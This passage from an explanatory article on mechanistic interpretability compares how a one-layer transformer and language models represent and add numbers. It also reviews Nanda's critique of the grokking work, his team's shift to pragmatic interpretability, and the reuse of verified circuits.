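| Representation of a number | points on several circles | points on several circles, with a line for size |
| Periods | 113/k, with a different set of k for each random seed | mostly 2, 5, 10 and longer decimal periods, in several models |
| Combining the inputs | formulas for the heads and neurons explain most of the activity | neurons produce waves for the sum, but the exact steps are uncertain |
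| Other methods present | leftover memorization | last-digit lookup, rough estimates, possibly many heuristics |
| Carrying between digits | not needed | needed for numbers split into several tokens |

The best-supported similarity between the one-layer transformer and language models is that both represent numbers periodically. They use different periods, which makes sense. A network that adds modulo 113 gains nothing from preferring one non-zero frequency to another, because 113 is prime. But language models work with decimal notation, which makes remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 useful for many tasks involving numbers.

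Waves alone don't explain how a model coordinates the digits of long numbers, a problem the small network doesn't have. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model by Wen and co-workers in which an internal signal tracks the carry. In sums of, for example, ten-digit numbers, noise can push that signal over the boundary between two digits, which produces an error of one.

The models in these studies also date from 2024 or earlier, and most have fewer than ten billion weights, so the studies don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 add.

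### Nanda's case that the result is overrated

Before any of these studies appeared, Nanda wrote in a review of his own *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that people took too much interest in the algorithm and in grokking. He thought his techniques were too specific to modular addition and waves to be of much use on real models, though he still hoped they would help explain how language models add.

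That hope has largely come true. Researchers have used Fourier analysis to find number representations in several language models, and Goodfire says its team would not have found the addition mechanism without earlier work on Fourier waves. But the success is limited to numbers. Fourier analysis worked because the researchers knew which quantity to vary and could list its values in order. Most of what a language model does, such as judging whether an argument is sound, has no comparable list of values.

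His second objection is that grokking misleads people about how language models learn. Grokking requires many passes over the same data and a narrow range of settings. Nanda had written in 2022 that it was probably not relevant to large models, which rarely see the same example twice. He still thought it gave some hints that individual circuits form suddenly, but wanted much more evidence from real models. He also doubted that a model would suddenly grok something like "true reasoning", which is more likely to combine many circuits that develop at different times.

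Nanda also warned that people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret. The studies of addition support this. GPT-J's method for adding two-digit numbers uses thousands of neurons across many layers, and the researchers who mapped it could not identify the exact step that combines the inputs, even though they already had a detailed hypothesis from the small network.

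He therefore considered further work on small algorithmic tasks "largely played out". He eventually wanted to reverse engineer artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He thought even small language models were decent stand-ins for such systems, but networks trained on one algorithm were not, unless someone designed the task to capture an important property of real models.

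In the same review, Nanda nevertheless describes the work's main impact as showing that researchers can recover a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He also used the paper in a talk called *Mechanistic Interpretability* to persuade sceptics that mechanistic understanding is "at least possible". This is compatible with his criticism, because one clear success can show that such understanding is possible without showing that the same approach will work on a much larger network. Repeating the success on another small task adds little to the proof that it is possible.

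### Pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025, Nanda, who now led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had moved further from the original ambition. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about two blog posts he had published the day before, he explained why the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. It would instead work on safety problems in current models and judge its progress by proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the problems the team ultimately cares about.

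The modular addition project aimed to explain as much of a network as possible. Under the pragmatic approach, a partial explanation is good enough if it helps with a task that matters, and a simpler method may be preferable if it helps more. This suits large models, where a complete explanation isn't available. However, success on a proxy task doesn't guarantee success on the real problem, particularly if that problem is a hidden behaviour the task's designers did not anticipate.

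Other researchers still want to know the mechanism itself. Goodfire argues that to control, debug and eventually design models, people need to understand both the models' representations and the computations that use them. It is developing methods to find mechanisms like the addition module at scale. In the study of months, a researcher who saw only the circle might have predicted that the model adds by moving round it, and would have been wrong about both the method and the source of many errors.

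Complete explanations of small networks may also have direct uses. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, and copied its weights into a larger network, which they then trained on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network learned to answer accurately and used the inserted circuits for both operations. This shows that an understood circuit can survive further training and be used for a new task, though it is a long way from assembling a language model out of understood parts.

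Small networks are also useful for checking interpretability methods. On a language model, researchers usually can't tell whether a method has found the real mechanism, because nobody knows what the mechanism is. For modular addition they have a detailed answer to compare with, and for related tasks they can turn an explanation into a proof about the model's accuracy. *Assign and Add* (2026) compares the known result with a small model that adds numbers given either directly or through variables. It checks whether the input to each neuron is the sum of two waves, one for each number, with the same frequency but separate phases.

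The researchers use the known adding circuit as a reference point for studying a new step, in which the model finds the value of a variable before adding it. Variables are common in the code and mathematics that language models process, so this is closer to the kind of small task that Nanda had said would still be worth studying.
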